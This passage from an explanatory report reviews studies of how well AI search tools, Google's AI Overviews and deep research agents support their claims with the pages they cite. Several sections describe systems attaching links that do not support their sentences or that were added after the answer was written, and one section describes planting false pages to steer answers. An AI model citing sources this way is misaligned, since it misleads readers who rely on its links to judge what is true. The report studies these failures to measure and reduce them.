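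As the systems moved from copied passages to free writing, the raters' scores for usefulness rose by as much as 200%, but the share of sentences with full support fell by as much as half. Checking a sentence took up to three times as long as it did for a quoted answer, and paraphrasing alone added more than 40% to the checking time. A reader checking a quotation has to find the words on the page and make sure the context hasn't changed their meaning. A paraphrase adds the step of comparing two wordings.

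About 3 in 1,383 citations in the quoted answers were bad, and all of the bad ones took words out of context, as the seizure snippet did. One answer quoted "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right" from a web page about Indian law, but the page was an exam question in which students had to judge whether the statement was correct.

The results suggest that answers can be both useful and well supported. The entailed answers seemed about as useful as Gemini's, but the share of their sentences with full support was more than five times Gemini's 15.0%. The researchers' own systems chose the quotations first and wrote from them, while Gemini's "double-check" feature found at least some of its links after the model had written the answer. A company can therefore get much of the benefit of quotation by choosing passages first and then summarizing them faithfully. A liability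 rule that protected only exact copies would push companies to quote instead, which would make answers quicker to check but much less useful.

The raters who scored usefulness judged whether an answer seemed helpful but did not check whether it was true. For some tasks, none of the five steps works well. For example, a patient who needs a medical record explained in plain language can't use quotations from it, but would also struggle to notice a mistake in a summary.

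### Newer products

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 common medical questions. Its software, SourceCheckup, checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. The cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model. Even with web search, GPT-4o had no support for about 30% of its statements.

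An earlier version of the research, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports that models without web search gave working web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with web search did not invent addresses, but nearly half of its answers contained at least one statement that the references did not support. The software's judgments matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

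For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC used journalists instead of software to rate answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries took part, and the journalists found a significant problem in 45% of more than 3,000 answers, according to ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. Library Learning Space reports that 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major errors of fact. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. Broadcasters know the news well, but they aren't neutral judges because they compete with these assistants for audiences.

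Three groups tested Google's AI Overviews in 2026 and got very different results. Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, ran its test for the New York Times using SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI compiled. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the overviews were right 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. But the answers also became harder to verify, as the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Google said the study had "serious holes", objecting that people don't typically search for such questions and that some of SimpleQA's own answers are wrong.

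In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied overviews for searches that were trending in March and April 2026. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the linked pages failed to support 11.0% of them. Most of the unsupported claims appeared on none of the linked pages. About 2.7% of all claims contradicted a linked page.

In September 2026, Google's overviews did much worse in *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026). The researchers entered 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built with doctors. They estimate that the linked pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had links.

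| Test | Questions | What the software compared | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Oumi | Difficult facts | Each claim with the exact passages Google linked to | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Each claim with the full text of all the linked pages | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Detailed health questions | Each linked statement with the pages linked to it | 57% |

Differences in method explain part of the gap. Oumi counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere on the linked page. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page in the overview's list backed it, even if the link beside the claim led to the wrong page. Subject matter alone can't explain the gap, because Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of health claims. But those claims came from only 74 overviews, all for trending searches, while the HealthBench questions averaged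 44 words and often described a particular patient.

All three figures are uncertain. Agnoli and colleagues' software was stricter than people, so they adjusted its result, and the true figure could be from 45% to 69%. Xu and colleagues couldn't read linked social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Agnoli and colleagues' method is closest to a reader opening the link next to a sentence, so their result is the most relevant to someone with a complicated medical question.

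### Longer reports and more searches

Deep research agents run dozens of searches and write a long report with links. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents at the consulting firm PwC. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, while GPT-5.4 scored 48%.

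More searching made this worse. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The links stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine information from many pages.

Their scoring may exaggerate the problem because it counts a link at the end of a passage as covering all the unlinked sentences before it, when the link may apply only to the last one. Other tests give conflicting estimates of how reliable these agents are. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one test with scores from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system got 65% for citation quality. Developers have released newer models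 since, so the rankings are already out of date. The tests are more consistent on the kind of error. The link leads to a real and relevant page that doesn't support the claim, as also happened with the legal research tools.

### Supported answers and true answers

Agnoli and colleagues also tested whether overviews with better support were more accurate. They had GPT-4.1 grade each overview against HealthBench's doctor-written lists of what a good answer should include and avoid. The grades had almost no relationship to the share of supported statements, and overviews with no links scored about as well as those with links. For 2,065 questions, the doctors had named a specific wrong or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews for those questions made such a claim.

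An unsupported sentence may still be less likely to be true than a supported one. About 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost were for omissions. A link can't help with those, because an answer may accurately report everything on a page that itself omits an important warning. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compares individual claims instead of whole answers, and finds that claims matching a page the system had found were more factual than claims matching none. Some of the accurate claims matched a page that the system had found but never linked to, so the system may have had evidence for a claim even when it gave no link.

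Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sites linked in Google's overviews had little to do with whether the overviews reported them correctly. They also found that the overviews cited more credible sites than the whole first page of search results did, but not more credible sites than the top three results. This helps explain why Agnoli and colleagues, who compared the overviews with the top five results, found that the overviews relied more on commercial health sites and less on hospitals and government agencies.

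### When the link comes after the answer

A model can cite a page that supports a sentence but didn't influence it. For example, if a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it can write that from memory and then link to any page that confirms it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They consider a citation faithful only if the model was given the page, the page supports the statement, and the page helped cause the model to write it.

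One could test whether the model got "six years" from Whitlock's profile by changing it to "four years" in the copy the model receives. If the model still wrote "six years" and linked to the profile, it must have got the number somewhere else. A reader of the original answer couldn't have known whether the number came from the profile, because the sentence and the link would have looked the same either way.

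Wallat and colleagues used a different test on Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They took a short phrase the model had written, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, it was probably matching words rather than using the document as evidence. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked it at random, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had identified it as relevant but not cited it.

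The paper's summary overstates this result by saying that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The experiment measured how often planted words attracted a citation, not how many ordinary citations are added after the model has arrived at its answer. It also covered only one model, now old, and assumed that adding the words didn't change how the model arrived at its answer. But it does show that a model can choose a link for a superficial reason. Some products are designed to have separate software look for links once the answer is finished. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that this could explain why their overviews were no more accurate with links than without, though their data can't show whether it does.

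A link that supports the sentence is enough for someone who only wants to know whether Whitlock advised the company, wherever the model got the information. It isn't enough for an auditor who wants to know why a system recommended one job applicant over another, because the links might lead to sensible reasons that played no part in the recommendation. Similarly, in a copyright suit, a link helps to show access to an article but not that the model took the sentence from it.

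### Planted pages

Outsiders can influence an answer without hidden instructions by publishing a false claim that the search software then finds. This works best on questions that few other pages address. If someone published a post titled "The accusations against Dana Whitlock", it might be the only page that matched a question about accusations against her. A system that only quoted would be as vulnerable to this as one that summarized.

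TechSpot reports that Google repeated false claims from a blog post by a BBC journalist. Language models make it easy to produce many such pages. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that AI Overviews cite AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after accounting for search rank. This suggests that a person who wants to influence the overviews needn't write the pages by hand. However, the result doesn't show that anyone planted the pages, and an AI-generated page isn't necessarily false.

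Sites where anyone can post are also common sources. In Oumi's test, Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common among 5,380 sources, according to The Decoder. A company could reduce the risk by requiring two independent sources for a damaging claim about a person. A single post would then not be enough, but the software would also have to recognize when several sites had copied the same post.

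### How often people open the links

Agnoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center study that tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked a link in it on only 1% of visits and were about half as likely to click an ordinary result as when there was no summary. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied.

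Someone who looks up a film's release date has little reason to check it, so the 1% figure for clicks doesn't prove that people are careless or show how often they check an answer that matters to them. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch doctors described checking the references that a model listed. One Dutch doctor used Perplexity because it gives its sources. Some of the doctors' checks were of whether a source was reliable, and they said that checking gave them a sense of security. But a doctor who checks only that the journal is respected will miss the error that the tests keep finding, in which a good source doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

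*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) argues that a list of sources can "simulate traceability". The reader gets a convenient answer but must then verify it, often without the time, medical knowledge or journal access to do so. Agnoli and colleagues also cite research showing that people trust a model's answers more when they include citations. The judge in James Keene's suit against Google reasoned in much the same way.

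### Unearned trust and a few careful readers

A link can therefore do harm even if it lets readers discover an error. Suppose 10,000 people read the false sentence about accusations against Whitlock, with a link to the newspaper article that clears her. If 1% open the article and half of them notice the contradiction, 50 people learn the truth. But if another 300 people, or 3% of all readers, would have doubted the sentence without the link and believe it because of the link, the link misleads more people than it corrects. On these assumptions, which are invented apart from the 1%, the company would mislead fewer people by leaving the link out.

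But if one of those 50 readers complains and the company corrects the answer, everyone who asks later benefits, including people who never open a link. Whitlock herself has a strong reason to check, and so do journalists, competitors and researchers. Links also gave the Munich publishers and Keene a simple way to show that Google's accusations had no basis in its own sources. Without links, they would have had to prove that no such source existed anywhere. This is the best argument for links. It doesn't require most readers to use them, but it does require the company to act on complaints, which, by Keene's account, Google repeatedly failed to do.

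Links also make large outside audits possible. Xu and colleagues could check 98,020 claims only because Google had named the pages behind them. But an auditor needs the pages as they stood when the model wrote the answer. Weather forecasts had changed by the time Xu and colleagues downloaded the linked pages, so many claims that may have been accurate looked false. Fewer than half of the claims in their climate category matched the pages. Showing the relevant passage beside each sentence, as GopherCite did, would also save readers from searching the page for it.

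The EBU and BBC want developers to publish their error rates regularly, by language and market. Developers could also run these tests before displaying an answer and remove the links that fail. A reader who saw an accusation against Whitlock without a link would at least have a reason to doubt it.
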